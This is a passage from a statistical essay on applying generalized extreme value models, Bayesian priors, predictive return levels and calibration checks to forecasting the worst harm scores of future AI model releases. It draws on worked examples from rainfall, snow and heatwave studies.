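If the true ξ is 0, a 95% interval from twelve releases runs from about −0.39 to 0.39. With μ = 5 and σ = 1, the 100-release level is 7.1 at the lower end and 17.9 at the upper end. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 190 releases.

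The standard error of ξ is large because there are too few maxima. Uncertainty about μ and σ adds very little to it. If the evaluator knew both exactly, the standard error from twelve releases would only fall from 0.20 to 0.19. At ξ = 0, each maximum is also more informative than a score above a threshold, since the formula behind Zhou's sample sizes gives a standard error of 1/√n for n such scores, or 0.29 for twelve.

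Knowing the upper endpoint would help far more. Huet and Prosdocimi also give the matrix for a GEV distribution with a known endpoint, which might suit air temperatures with a physical limit. Inverting it gives a standard error of 0.78|ξ|/√k. For ξ = −0.2 and twelve releases, this is 0.045 instead of 0.17. A harm score's upper limit of 1 may not be the endpoint of the maxima, since safeguards might keep every release below 0.8. If releases do reach 1, ties at that score make the GEV distribution a bad model anyway.

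The table probably understates the difficulty, because it relies on large-sample theory and assumes that the maxima are independent and follow one GEV distribution exactly. *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method* (2017) adds a bias term for real blocks, whose maxima are only approximately GEV. Small samples also produce some estimates of ξ that are far off, which is the main reason analysts in other fields use a prior to restrict ξ.

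### Priors from a formal rule

An evaluator with no strong views about ξ might want a prior that adds as little information as possible. Northrop and Attalides studied three standard rules for constructing one:

- The Jeffreys prior comes from the Fisher information and has the advantage that it gives the same answer however the analyst expresses the parameters.
- The maximal data information (MDI) prior maximises the average information that the data add. For the GEV distribution it is proportional to e^(−0.577(1 + ξ))/σ.
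- The uniform prior is flat in μ, ln σ and ξ. It does depend on how the analyst expresses the parameters, since a prior that is flat in ln σ is not flat in σ.

All three priors are improper, meaning that the total area under each is infinite. This is not a problem if the likelihood falls fast enough to make the area under the posterior finite. Otherwise, the posterior is also improper and doesn't define probabilities.

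The Jeffreys prior never gives a proper GEV posterior, however many releases there are. As ξ increases, the prior grows faster than any power of ξ, while the likelihood, averaged over μ and σ, shrinks only like a power. More data make the likelihood shrink faster, but never fast enough to offset the prior. The MDI prior also fails, because it grows exponentially as ξ becomes more negative. Restricting it to ξ ≥ −1 fixes this, and two maxima are then enough for a proper posterior. The restriction is reasonable because a GEV density with ξ below −1 rises to infinity at its upper endpoint, which is a strange model for rare events.

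With the uniform prior, four maxima are enough to give a proper posterior. Northrop and Attalides point out that this reverses the usual experience, in which the Jeffreys prior almost always gives a proper posterior and the uniform prior often doesn't. They also show that two maxima are enough with flat priors on μ and ln σ and any proper prior on ξ.

The truncated MDI prior can give a proper posterior, but it is still odd. It gives a 42% chance that ξ is above 0.5 and a 32% chance that ξ is above 1, where even the mean is infinite.

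Software may not warn the evaluator that a posterior is improper. In their proof for the Jeffreys prior, Northrop and Attalides use lower bounds on the prior and on the averaged likelihood. For twelve maxima, the product of these bounds falls to less than a millionth of its value at ξ = 0 by about ξ = 6, then grows without limit. Common samplers move through the parameter values in small random steps, so if the posterior has a similar shape, a sampler that starts near zero will almost never cross this low region. Its draws will form a smooth, believable histogram around zero, but the histogram's proportions are not probabilities, because the total area under the posterior is infinite.

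### Priors from long records

Hydrologists have records from thousands of sites, but rarely much data from any one of them. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (Britto and Bean, 2026) describes a worldwide study of 15,137 rainfall records, each 40 to 163 years long. Estimates of ξ from individual records ranged from −0.59 to 0.76. After adjusting for record length, the study's researchers estimated that ξ varies between sites with a mean of 0.114 and a standard deviation of 0.045, so most of the spread in the individual estimates was noise.

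The best-known prior of this kind dates from 2000, when Martins and Stedinger restricted ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5 and put a Beta(6, 9) distribution on that interval. They defined the tail index with the opposite sign, so in the notation used here their prior has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12. An estimate from 32 releases would have a standard error of about the same size, so when an evaluator combines the prior with data from twelve releases, the prior gets nearly three quarters of the weight. An estimate of 0.3 from the data then shrinks to about 0.15.

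Such strong priors are popular because small errors in ξ can cause large errors in the estimated extremes. Britto and Bean calculated the snow load that a building must withstand at four places in the United States. Lowering ξ by 0.05 reduced the load by 12% to 25%, while halving μ reduced it by only 1% to 13%. An evaluator who estimates ξ from twelve releases has a standard error of 0.2, which is four times that 0.05 change.

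Different fields use very different priors. *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) uses a Beta(1, 4) distribution on the same interval, because fits to annual maximum temperatures often give a negative ξ. That prior gives a 94% chance that ξ is negative, whereas the rainfall prior gives a 79% chance that it is positive. There is no obvious reason to prefer either prior for harm scores.

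### Priors from an expert

Few experts have an opinion about ξ, but they may have one about the scores. In *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, Bousquet and Keller (2018) asked an expert about annual maximum rainfall at a weather station in Corsica. The expert put the quartiles at 75, 100 and 150 mm, based on a nearby station. Bousquet and Keller then built a prior that acts like a small set of imaginary observations and adjusted it until its forecast of a new year's maximum had roughly those quartiles.

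The number of imaginary observations sets the strength of the prior. Bousquet and Keller fitted the Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull types separately, using three imaginary years for the Gumbel type and five for each of the others, which have an extra parameter. Entering the expert's quartiles directly as the three Gumbel observations gave a forecast with 150 mm at the 63rd percentile rather than the 75th, so they used 81, 93 and 101 mm instead.

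This approach would make an evaluator's assumptions easy to understand and dispute, because they would be expressed as imaginary releases, such as five alongside twelve real ones. The expert in Corsica guessed well, since the median of the 29 recorded maxima was 107.6 mm. But guesses about quartiles provide little information about ξ, because distributions with quite different tails can have the same quartiles.

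Coles and Tawn, in a 1996 rainfall study that Northrop and Attalides cite as an example of an expert prior, asked about return levels instead. Three return levels are enough to determine μ, σ and ξ, and for widely spaced levels there is a simple relationship:

(1,000-release level − 100-release level) / (100-release level − 10-release level) ≈ 10^ξ

If a red-teamer expects the 100-release level to be 2 points above the 10-release level, and the 1,000-release level to be another 3 points higher, those gaps imply ξ = 0.18. The red-teamer also has to say how unsure they are about each gap, which gives a distribution for ξ instead of a single value.

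A rainfall expert can draw on neighbouring stations and the physics of storms, but no red-teamer has seen anywhere near 100 comparable releases. A red-teamer's estimate of the 1,000-release level would therefore be little more than a guess.

### What could justify a prior for harm scores

Zhou's four estimates of ξ on the logit scale, which were zero or slightly negative, are the closest thing to direct evidence. They are relevant because a release's scores and their maximum share the same ξ, but they are based on the toxicity of ordinary completions from fairly small models, not on the harm from jailbreak attempts. Judge error is another reason to expect ξ near zero, since normally distributed errors have a tail with ξ = 0 and can hide a true ceiling.

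Pooling releases from several developers could eventually provide better evidence. If ten developers each had twelve releases with the same ξ, the standard error of a joint estimate would be about 0.06. This figure also assumes that the maxima are independent, which is doubtful because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

For now, a normal prior on ξ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 seems reasonable when scores are on the logit scale. It allows all three types of tail and makes extreme values of ξ unlikely. Yet even this mild prior carries as much information as about twelve releases, so the evaluator's assumption influences the estimate of ξ as much as all the tests combined.

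An evaluator who prefers hard limits could follow *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026), which keeps ξ between two chosen bounds by passing a normally distributed variable through an S-shaped function. The upper bound must be below 1, and a lower bound below 0 lets the posterior cover all three types.

### Padoan and Rizzelli's method

So far the discussion has treated the priors on μ and σ as flat. Choosing informative ones is awkward, because both parameters change with the number of attempts per release. Padoan and Rizzelli get around this with an empirical Bayes method, which uses the data to set part of the prior. They first calculate estimates μ̂ and σ̂, for instance by maximum likelihood. In their basic version,

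- μ has a normal prior with mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂;
- σ has a gamma prior scaled by σ̂;
- ξ has a Student-t prior with one degree of freedom, cut off at −1, which does not depend on the data.

The method uses the data twice. Partly for this reason, the result is not a genuine posterior, as Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) acknowledge in *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series*. Using the data twice has only a small effect on the estimate of μ. At ξ = 0, the prior on μ adds about as much information as one and a quarter extra releases, so with twelve real releases it makes the estimate only about 5% more precise than it should be.

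The prior on ξ is a bigger concern because it gives a one in three chance that ξ is above 1. Data from twelve releases would usually make such values very unlikely, and an evaluator can also use a narrower prior, since the theory allows almost any prior that is positive and continuous around the true ξ.

Their sampler, an adaptive version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, works as follows.

1. Start from some values of μ, σ and ξ.
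2. Propose new values by drawing from a normal distribution centred on the current ones.
3. Divide the likelihood times the prior at the new values by the same product at the current values. If the ratio is 1 or more, move. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio. A proposal that puts an observed maximum outside the GEV limits has a ratio of zero, so the sampler always rejects it.
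4. Record the current values, whether or not they have changed.
5. After the first 100 steps, match the shape of the proposal distribution to the spread and correlations of the draws so far. Throughout, adjust the size of the steps so that the sampler accepts about 23% of proposals.
6. Repeat from step 2, and discard the early draws.

In their simulations, Padoan and Rizzelli ran 50,000 steps and kept the last 20,000. Each draw of μ, σ and ξ also gives a draw of any return level.

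They prove that the posterior concentrates around the true parameters as the number of blocks k and the block size m both grow, with errors that shrink roughly as 1/√k. The posterior also approaches a normal distribution whose variance comes from the same Fisher information as before. The method can therefore improve on the standard errors in the table only through the prior on ξ.

A further theorem shows that 95% credible intervals, which contain 95% of the posterior probability, cover the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. This requires √k × A(m) to go to zero, where A(m) describes how far the maximum of m attempts still is from the GEV form. Otherwise the bias is not negligible relative to the random error, because adding blocks reduces only the random error. For a standard Pareto distribution, A(m) shrinks like 1/m, so k has to grow more slowly than m².

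With only twelve releases, this condition is unlikely to be the main problem. Normal tails are a hard case because their maxima approach the GEV limit very slowly. The limit is ξ = 0, but the maximum of 1,000 normally distributed scores behaves roughly as if ξ were −0.08, and the maximum of 10,000 as if it were −0.06. Both errors are small compared with a standard error of 0.20.

Padoan and Rizzelli tested the method on nine distributions with true ξ of 1, 0 or −1/3. They used 20 blocks of 40 draws, 30 of 60, 50 of 109 and 100 of 234, and repeated each test 1,000 times. With 20 blocks, for the three distributions they report in detail, 95% intervals based on posterior percentiles contained the true ξ 94.1% to 96.3% of the time and the true 100-block return level 93.4% to 94.6% of the time. The method did well on the gamma distribution even though that distribution violated the condition on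 k and m.

This is encouraging, but they did not test samples as small as twelve blocks, and every block came from the same distribution. Intervals with good coverage can also be wide. When they applied the method to the strongest Atlantic hurricane winds of each year from 1915 to 2020, the 95% interval for ξ ran from −0.46 to −0.20, even with 106 annual maxima. Carl and colleagues extend the theory to dependent data, but only to stationary series.

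### Checking sensitivity to the prior

A simplified example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose twelve releases give an estimate of ξ = 0 with a standard error of 0.20, and that μ = 5 and σ = 1 are known. The return levels below use the posterior mean of ξ.

| Prior on ξ | Prior chance that ξ > 0 | Posterior mean of ξ | 100-release level | 1,000-release level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat from −0.5 to 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
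| MDI, cut off at −1 | 56% | −0.023 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Rainfall, Beta(6, 9) | 79% | 0.074 | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Temperature, Beta(1, 4) | 6% | −0.172 | 8.2 | 9.0 |

The flat and MDI priors hardly differ, despite all the theory about them. The large gap is between the priors that come from other fields. An evaluator can look for the same problem in a real analysis with these steps:

1. Before looking at the scores, choose at least three priors on ξ: one nearly flat, one that makes a heavy tail likely and one that makes a ceiling likely. Divide 0.48 by each prior's variance to see roughly how many releases it is worth.
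2. Simulate series of twelve maxima from each prior, using plausible values of μ and σ. If many of the series contain absurd scores, narrow the prior.
3. Check from the theorems that each posterior is proper, since the sampler's output can't prove it. Then run at least three samplers from widely separated starting points. Britto and Bean accept a run only if a statistic that compares the samplers, R̂, is at most 1.05 and the draws are worth more than 400 independent ones.
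4. Compare the standard deviation of ξ before and after adding the data. If it has barely changed, the posterior for ξ is mostly the prior.
5. If the prior has hard limits, check whether the posterior piles up against one of them. When an estimate fell outside their preferred range of −0.1 to 0.23, Britto and Bean refitted the model with a tight prior just inside the limit. That may be sensible for snow, where long records support the range. For harm scores, the evaluator should widen the limits and fit the model again.
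6. Compare the forecast that the decision depends on. If the developer would delay a release when the 100-release level is above 10, the rainfall prior in the example leads to a delay and the other three do not. The evaluator should then report all four results, along with the reasons for each prior.

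## From the posterior to a return level and a forecast

Sampling from the posterior gives the evaluator thousands of plausible combinations of μ, σ and ξ. The developer probably wants a single number, but the evaluator can calculate at least four different ones from the same draws.

| Output | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in return level | Put one fitted set of parameters into the formula for z_T | If the fit were exactly right, what score would a release exceed with probability 1/T? |
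| Posterior of the return level | Calculate z_T for every draw | Where does the true T-release level probably lie? |
| Predictive return level | Find the score x at which 1 − G(x), averaged over the draws, equals 1/T | What score does the next release have a 1/T chance of exceeding, given what we don't know about the parameters? |
| Chance of passing a threshold u within N releases | Average 1 − G(u)^N over the draws | How likely is the worst of the next N releases to score above u? |

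The plug-in level is the most common of the four, and the only one that ignores uncertainty about the parameters. The posterior of the return level expresses that uncertainty as an interval, but the developer must still choose which value in it to plan for. The predictive level removes that choice by combining parameter uncertainty and the random variation between releases into a single value. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, recommend plotting predictive levels instead of plug-in ones.

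Padoan and Rizzelli prove that the predictive distribution from their method approaches the true distribution of a future maximum as the blocks grow larger and more numerous, and that its quantiles approach the true return levels. But the theorem holds T fixed while the number of blocks grows, so it might support estimating a 20-release level from hundreds of releases but provides little support for estimating a 1,000-release level from twelve.

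### A worked posterior

Suppose scores are on the logit scale, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 are known, and the posterior gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to ξ = −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The standard deviation of ξ is then 0.15, about what an evaluator would get by combining twelve releases with the normal prior suggested in the previous section. In a real analysis μ and σ would also be uncertain, so the forecasts would be less certain than these.

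For the 20-release level, −ln(1 − 1/20) = 0.0513, and the return level formulas give

ξ = −0.2: 1 + 2.5 × (1 − 0.0513^0.2) = 1 + 2.5 × 0.448 = 2.12

ξ = 0: 1 − 0.5 × ln(0.0513) = 1 + 0.5 × 2.970 = 2.49

ξ = 0.2: 1 + 2.5 × (0.0513^(−0.2) − 1) = 1 + 2.5 × 0.811 = 3.03

The posterior of the 20-release level consists of these three levels, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The plug-in estimate uses ξ = 0, which is both the posterior mean and the most probable value.

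| Return period | Level if ξ = −0.2 | Level if ξ = 0 (plug-in) | Level if ξ = 0.2 | Posterior mean of the level | Predictive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 releases | 2.12 | 2.49 | 3.03 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| 100 releases | 2.50 | 3.30 | 4.77 | 3.50 | 3.65 |
| 1,000 releases | 2.87 | 4.45 | 8.45 | 5.18 | 6.33 |

At 20 releases the choice between the plug-in and predictive levels hardly matters. At 100 releases they are 3.30 and 3.65. To check the predictive figure, take a score of 3.65, which is (3.65 − 1)/0.5 = 5.3 scale units above μ. If ξ = −0.2, the upper endpoint is 1 + 0.5/0.2 = 3.5, so no release can score 3.65. The chance of exceeding it is 0.50% if ξ = 0 and 2.66% if ξ = 0.2, and the average is

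0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.50% + 0.3 × 2.66% = 1.0%

The same calculation for the plug-in level of 3.30 gives a probability of 1.5%, so under the evaluator's posterior about one release in 65 would exceed the supposed 100-release level.

About 99% of the chance of exceeding 6.33, the predictive level at 1,000 releases, comes from the heavy-tailed case, ξ = 0.2. The level therefore depends heavily on the posterior probability of that case, 0.3, much of which comes from the prior.

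The posterior mean of a return level also depends on the scale used for averaging. Averaging the three 100-release levels on the logit scale and converting back gives a score of 0.971. Converting each level first and then averaging gives 0.961, which is below the plug-in level of 0.964. Medians and predictive levels don't have this problem, because a quantile converted to another scale is still the same quantile. The predictive 100-release level is 0.975 on the original scale, whether the evaluator calculates it there or converts it from the logit scale.

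### One release and ten releases

Now take a threshold of 3.5, or 0.97 on the original scale. It is exactly 5 scale units above μ, so the chance that the next release exceeds it is

ξ = −0.2: 0, because 3.5 is the upper endpoint

ξ = 0: 1 − exp(−e^(−5)) = 0.67%

ξ = 0.2: 1 − exp(−2^(−5)) = 3.08%

The weighted average is 1.2%, and 77% of that comes from the heavy-tailed case. An evaluator who reported only the forecast for ξ = −0.2 would tell the developer that such a score is impossible.

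For ten releases, the evaluator has to raise G to the tenth power separately for each ξ. This gives chances of 0, 6.5% and 26.8%, and an average of 10.7%. Starting from the single-release figure of 1.2% and treating the ten releases as independent gives 1 − (1 − 0.0119)^10 = 11.3%, which is too high.

The mistake is treating the ten releases as independent, which they are only if we know ξ. They all share the same unknown ξ, so the result for one release changes the forecast for the rest. If the next release scores above 3.5, the probability that ξ = 0.2 rises from 30% to 77%, and the chance that the following release also exceeds 3.5 rises from 1.2% to 2.5%. If nine releases in a row stay below 3.5, the chance that the tenth exceeds it falls to 1.05%.

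Both calculations imply the same expected number of exceedances in ten releases, about 0.12. When the releases share an unknown ξ, those exceedances are more likely to fall in the same series, so more series have none. By Jensen's inequality, the average of G^N is never smaller than the Nth power of the average of G.

For ten releases this error is small and on the cautious side, but it becomes serious over longer periods. For 100 releases, the correct chance of passing 3.5 is 48%, while the shortcut gives 70%. With still more releases, the shortcut approaches 100%, but the correct chance approaches only 70% because there is a 30% probability that no release can ever exceed 3.5.

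The shared ξ also changes the meaning of a return period. On average, one of 100 releases still exceeds the predictive level of 3.65, but the chance that at least one does is 44%, compared with 63% when the parameters are known. If ξ = 0.2, about 2.7 of the 100 releases would exceed that level on average, and if ξ = −0.2, none would.

Ignoring uncertainty about ξ causes a much larger error than averaging in the wrong order. Suppose the developer wants a score that all ten releases have a 95% chance of staying below. Fixing ξ = 0 gives 3.64, but under the full posterior, the chance that at least one of the ten releases exceeds 3.64 is 9.2%, nearly twice the intended 5%. The correct level is 4.23, or 0.986 on the original scale.

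### Calculating the outputs from posterior draws

With a continuous posterior, the calculation is the same except that each draw of μ, σ and ξ has equal weight.

1. For each draw, calculate the T-release level. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these levels give a 95% credible interval.
2. For each draw, calculate G(u) for the threshold u. If u is above the draw's upper endpoint, G(u) is 1, and if u is below the lower endpoint, G(u) is 0. The average of 1 − G(u) is the forecast for the next release.
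3. To find the predictive T-release level, repeat step 2 with different values of u until the average equals 1/T.
4. For N releases, raise each draw's G(u) to the power N, then average 1 − G(u)^N.

Padoan and Rizzelli also describe a simpler interval for the return level, the posterior mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This interval relies on the posterior being close to normal, which it usually won't be with twelve releases. In the example, the 100-release level rises by 0.80 when ξ goes from −0.2 to 0, and by 1.47 when ξ goes from 0 to 0.2. Percentiles can reflect this skew, unlike a symmetric interval.

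An evaluator could also pick one draw of μ, σ and ξ, simulate all ten future releases from it, record the highest score, and repeat with another draw. Picking new parameters for each release would reproduce the 11.3% error.

Simulation is noisier than step 2, because each simulated score either passes the threshold or doesn't. With 20,000 independent draws in the worked example, simulating one release per draw gives the 1.2% forecast a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, compared with about 0.01 when averaging the exact probabilities. Draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo are correlated, so both errors would be larger in practice.

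The evaluator should avoid reporting the average forecast score, because on the logit scale that average is infinite if the posterior gives any probability to ξ ≥ 1, as it does under Padoan and Rizzelli's standard prior. The predictive quantiles and threshold probabilities are still finite.

### The Venezuelan rainfall of 1999

A rainstorm in Venezuela is the best-known example of how much these choices can matter. In December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell on the coast in one day, almost three times the previous record. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, report that the storm caused an estimated 30,000 deaths and that earlier analyses using simple extreme value techniques had given no particular cause for concern.

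Maiquetia airport had annual rainfall maxima going back to 1951, about four times as many blocks as the evaluator's twelve releases. Engineers had fitted a Gumbel distribution, which fixes ξ at zero. According to Sisson and colleagues, a Gumbel fit to the data from before 1999 implied that a storm as large as the one that year would come once in about 17.6 million years.

Coles and Pericchi replaced the Gumbel distribution with the full GEV family, averaged over the posterior, used daily rainfall instead of only annual maxima, and let the tail differ between a wet and a dry season. Sisson and colleagues give the return period under each model. They also apply the annual models to Lago de Managua in Nicaragua, where inflow during Hurricane Mitch in 1998 was more than double the previous record. The fits below all exclude the disaster itself.

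| Model | Return period of the 1999 rainfall (years) | Return period of Mitch's inflow (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, plug-in | 17,600,000 | 823,570 |
| Gumbel, predictive | 2,170,000 | 343,042 |
| GEV, plug-in | 4,280 | 916 |
| GEV, predictive | 660 | 311 |
| Daily data, one season, predictive | 260 | – |
| Daily data, two seasons, predictive | 130 | – |

Estimating ξ from the data made by far the largest difference in Venezuela, cutting the return period by a factor of about 4,100. Averaging over the posterior then cut it by a factor of 6.5, using daily data by 2.5, and modelling the seasons by 2. The second row shows that Bayesian methods need not fix a bad model. Averaging over uncertainty in μ and σ still gave a return period of more than two million years, because the model allowed no uncertainty about ξ.

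Under the two-season model, Coles and Pericchi put the chance of such a storm within 50 years at about one third. A 130-year predictive return period gives 32% if one treats the 50 years as independent after averaging over the posterior. As with the ten releases, computing the 50-year chance for each posterior draw and then averaging would give a lower figure, though still far from negligible.

There is good reason to be suspicious of this result, because Coles and Pericchi built the better model after the storm and knew what it had to explain. Sisson and colleagues tested an obvious choice to question, the use of two seasons, by treating the number as unknown, with equal prior probabilities for one and two. Using only data from before the storm, they found an 87% posterior probability of two seasons, 12% of three and almost none of one. The predictive return period barely changed. This check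 is useful, but Coles and Pericchi also co-wrote the second paper, and it tests only one of the choices they made with hindsight.

Another criticism is that the analysis used daily rainfall, although the rain fell over three days, from 14 to 16 December. Standard models of single-day extremes don't handle clusters of rare events well, so even a model with the right tail for daily rainfall could badly underestimate a three-day total. The rain also broke the gauge, so the next day's extreme rainfall went unrecorded. *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* (2003), by the same three statisticians, repeated the analysis for rainfall over different lengths of time and reached broadly similar conclusions.

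The cautious model also has drawbacks. Sisson and colleagues had 35 annual maxima for San Juan in Puerto Rico, and they estimated ξ at 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20, about what the large-sample formula gives for twelve releases. The 100-year daily rainfall was 326 mm under the plug-in GEV fit and 416 mm under the predictive distribution. The 500-year levels were 507 mm and 938 mm, respectively. Hydrologists told the researchers that the most extreme predictions were physically unrealistic, and Sisson and colleagues concede that building to such levels may be too expensive.

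They tried cutting off the GEV distribution at a physical limit, but they recommend this only when the limit is known. An evaluator who works on the logit scale will never forecast an impossible score, but may still forecast scores unrealistically close to 1 for future releases.

### Whether a 1% forecast comes true 1% of the time

We can't judge from one extreme storm whether predictive levels are right on average, because levels that are too cautious everywhere could still look good after a disaster. Calibration is a fairer test. Across many forecasts, new maxima should exceed the predicted 100-block level about 1% of the time.

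Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, show why this matters with the example of a government that manages 1,000 flood defences. If each defence has a true 1% chance of failing this year, the government can plan for about ten failures. If engineers set the defences using plug-in levels, the government should expect more than ten.

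A developer can't check calibration from its own releases in any reasonable time. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of exceeding the estimated 100-release level, rather than the intended 1%. The chance of seeing no exceedance in ten releases is then 82%, compared with 90% if the forecast is right. The evaluator has to check calibration with simulations, where the true distribution is known.

For exponential data, however, the test needs only algebra. Suppose n past scores come from an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, and S is their sum. If the forecast level is c × S for some constant c, then the chance that the next score exceeds it, averaged over all possible datasets, is

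(1 + c)^(−n)

The unknown mean cancels out. For n = 12, the plug-in 1% level is ln(100) = 4.61 times the sample mean, so c = 4.61/12 = 0.384. The actual chance of exceeding that level is 1.384^(−12), or 2.0%, twice the stated chance. To get exactly 1%, c must be 100^(1/12) − 1 = 0.468, so the level is 5.61 times the sample mean. Jewson and colleagues derive the same predictive level from a Bayesian analysis with a prior proportional to one over the rate.

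Jewson and colleagues call a prior chosen to make forecasts calibrated a calibrating prior. For a GEV distribution with a known ξ, a prior proportional to 1/σ makes the forecasts exactly calibrated. This works because shifting and rescaling the scores can turn any GEV distribution into any other with the same ξ, so the error rate can't depend on the true μ and σ. Shifting and rescaling can't change ξ, so when ξ is unknown, the theory doesn't supply an exactly calibrated prior, and Jewson and colleagues had to look for a good one by trial and error.

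A simulation study generated thousands of datasets of 50 maxima from a GEV distribution with ξ = −0.25, estimated return levels from each one, and calculated how often a new maximum would exceed them. With maximum likelihood, new maxima exceeded the estimated 50-year level 1.38 times as often as they should have, the 100-year level 1.69 times as often, and the 200-year level 2.24 times as often, or about once every 89 years.

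Switching to probability-weighted moments, another common way of fitting the GEV distribution, barely helped, because it also produces a single set of parameters. Averaging over μ and σ while keeping ξ at its maximum likelihood estimate reduced the error, but it remained large. The best method tested used the 1/σ prior with a flat prior on ξ. Its calibration was close to perfect with 100 maxima and noticeably worse with 25.

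The Jeffreys prior did worse than maximum likelihood. It never gives a proper GEV posterior, as the previous section explained, but the test was still possible because it used an approximation that adds a correction to the maximum likelihood forecast. The correction needs only the prior's slope near the maximum likelihood estimate, so the approximation gives a forecast even when the posterior is improper.

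Jewson and colleagues also applied their methods to a 2018 heatwave at De Bilt in the Netherlands, using 122 years of temperatures and allowing for a warming trend. The plug-in GEV model gave a return period of 90 years. Three models that averaged over parameter uncertainty, including one GEV model, gave 34 to 52 years. So parameter uncertainty can make a large difference to the return period even with ten times as many blocks as the evaluator has.

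### Calibration with very few blocks

The results for small samples are much worse. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) extends the tests to samples of 5 to 200. In one of its GEV examples with ten maxima, a new maximum exceeds the supposed 500-block plug-in level about once in 15 to 20 blocks, more than 25 times as often as forecast. Even with 100 maxima, a new maximum exceeds the supposed 400-block level about once in 160 blocks. Adding parameters to describe a trend makes the problem worse.

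Plug-in ceilings are unreliable too. When a fit gives a negative ξ, the estimated ceiling is too low about half the time. In simulations with ten observations and a trend in the location, about 5% of new values exceeded the estimated ceiling, even though the fitted model gave them zero probability. If the posterior gives some probability to ξ ≥ 0, the predictive distribution has no ceiling, so it never rules out high values in this way.

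Calibrating priors reduce these errors, but the *Reference Charts* still show large gaps between forecast and actual rates for samples of 10 to 30 when the return period is longer than about ten blocks. An evaluator with twelve releases is in this range. The gaps come partly from the approximation used to calculate the forecasts, so a full Markov chain Monte Carlo analysis might reduce them. An informative prior on ξ might also help, but Jewson and colleagues did not test one.

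This is consistent with the good results that Padoan and Rizzelli reported for 20 blocks, because they tested whether intervals contained the true level. A wide interval can contain the true level even if new maxima exceed the evaluator's single reported level far too often.

For small samples, Jewson and colleagues suggest considering a simpler distribution. With 25 maxima and a true ξ of −0.01, a Gumbel model with a calibrating prior was better calibrated than the GEV model. With a true ξ of −0.25, even a normal distribution did better. But the Gumbel distribution was disastrous in the Venezuelan case. The Gumbel model did better in the simulations when ξ was almost exactly zero, and an evaluator with twelve releases can't tell whether it is. I would therefore be wary of using a Gumbel model for harm scores, even though it might well be more accurate.

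 A posterior that keeps several values of ξ in play is the safer default.

Even a genuine prior guarantees calibration only on average over the parameter values it allows. In the worked example, the predictive 100-release level of 3.65 has a 1% chance of being too low for the next release, averaged over the three values of ξ. The chance is zero if ξ = −0.2, 0.5% if ξ = 0 and 2.7% if ξ = 0.2. If harm scores have a heavy tail (ξ = 0.2), the evaluator's "1%" forecasts will therefore fail nearly three times as often as they should.

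The evaluator can measure this before showing a forecast to anyone:

1. Choose a true ξ, for instance −0.2, and simulate several thousand series of twelve maxima from a GEV distribution with that ξ.
2. Analyse each series with the prior and the software planned for the real data, and record the predictive 10-, 20- and 100-release levels.
3. Use the true GEV distribution to calculate the chance that a thirteenth release exceeds each level, and average these chances over the simulated series.
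4. Repeat with ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.2.

If the average chance of exceeding the 20-release level were 4% at ξ = −0.2 and 9% at ξ = 0.2, the evaluator could report that range beside the nominal 5%. These simulations draw all thirteen releases from the same distribution, so the range would include errors from limited data but not from changes between model generations.

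## Whether the score distribution stays the same across model generations

Every forecast in the previous section assumed that past and future maxima come from the same GEV distribution. *Time Varying Extremes* (Müller and Watson, 2024) gives the condition for this, which is that every block contains the same number of scores, drawn from the same distribution. An evaluator can keep the number of attempts fixed, but the developer changes the score distribution with almost every release, usually on purpose.

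### A mixture of releases

Suppose release i has its own location μ_i, while σ and ξ are the same for all releases. Before anyone knows μ_i, the distribution of the maximum is an average over its possible values:

P(M ≤ x) = average over μ_i of G(x; μ_i, σ, ξ)

Statisticians call this a mixture. The limit theorem justifies using G within each release, but it doesn't imply that the mixture is a GEV distribution. The μ_i depend on how developers train and protect their models, and they aren't maxima of anything. A few special distributions of μ_i produce a GEV mixture, but we have no reason to expect developers' choices to follow one.

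Suppose scores are on the logit scale and every release has σ = 0.5 and ξ = −0.2, so that no maximum can be more than 2.5 above its release's location μ. Nine releases in ten have μ = 1, and the tenth has weak safeguards and μ = 4. The standard deviation of the maxima is 0.53 within each type of release. The difference in μ between the two types contributes a standard deviation of 0.90, which accounts for 75% of the total variance.

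The GEV distribution with the same mean, variance and skewness as this mixture has ξ = 0.08. It has a mildly heavy tail and no upper limit, even though no release can score above 6.5.

| Return period | True level of the mixture | Level from the matching GEV |
|---|---|---|
| 10 releases | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 releases | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 releases | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 releases | 5.5 | 7.7 |

The matching ξ is −0.27 if half the releases are weak and −0.89 if nine in ten are. The tail within each release is the same in all three cases, so the fitted ξ mostly reflects how many releases are weak. Other fitting methods would give somewhat different values but would have the same problem.

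More testing makes the differences between releases matter more in this example. With ten times as many attempts, the scale within each release shrinks to 0.32 while the gap between types stays at 3, so the gap's share of the variance rises from 75% to 88%.

The GEV distribution can often describe skewed data well over a moderate range, whatever produced them, but it can underestimate more extreme levels. Suppose μ_i follows a normal distribution and varies so much that the variation within releases is negligible. The matching GEV then puts the 100-release level 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, when the correct figure is 2.33. For the 1,000-release level, the GEV gives 2.71 and the correct figure is 3.09. The GEV also has an upper limit 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the normal distribution has no upper limit.

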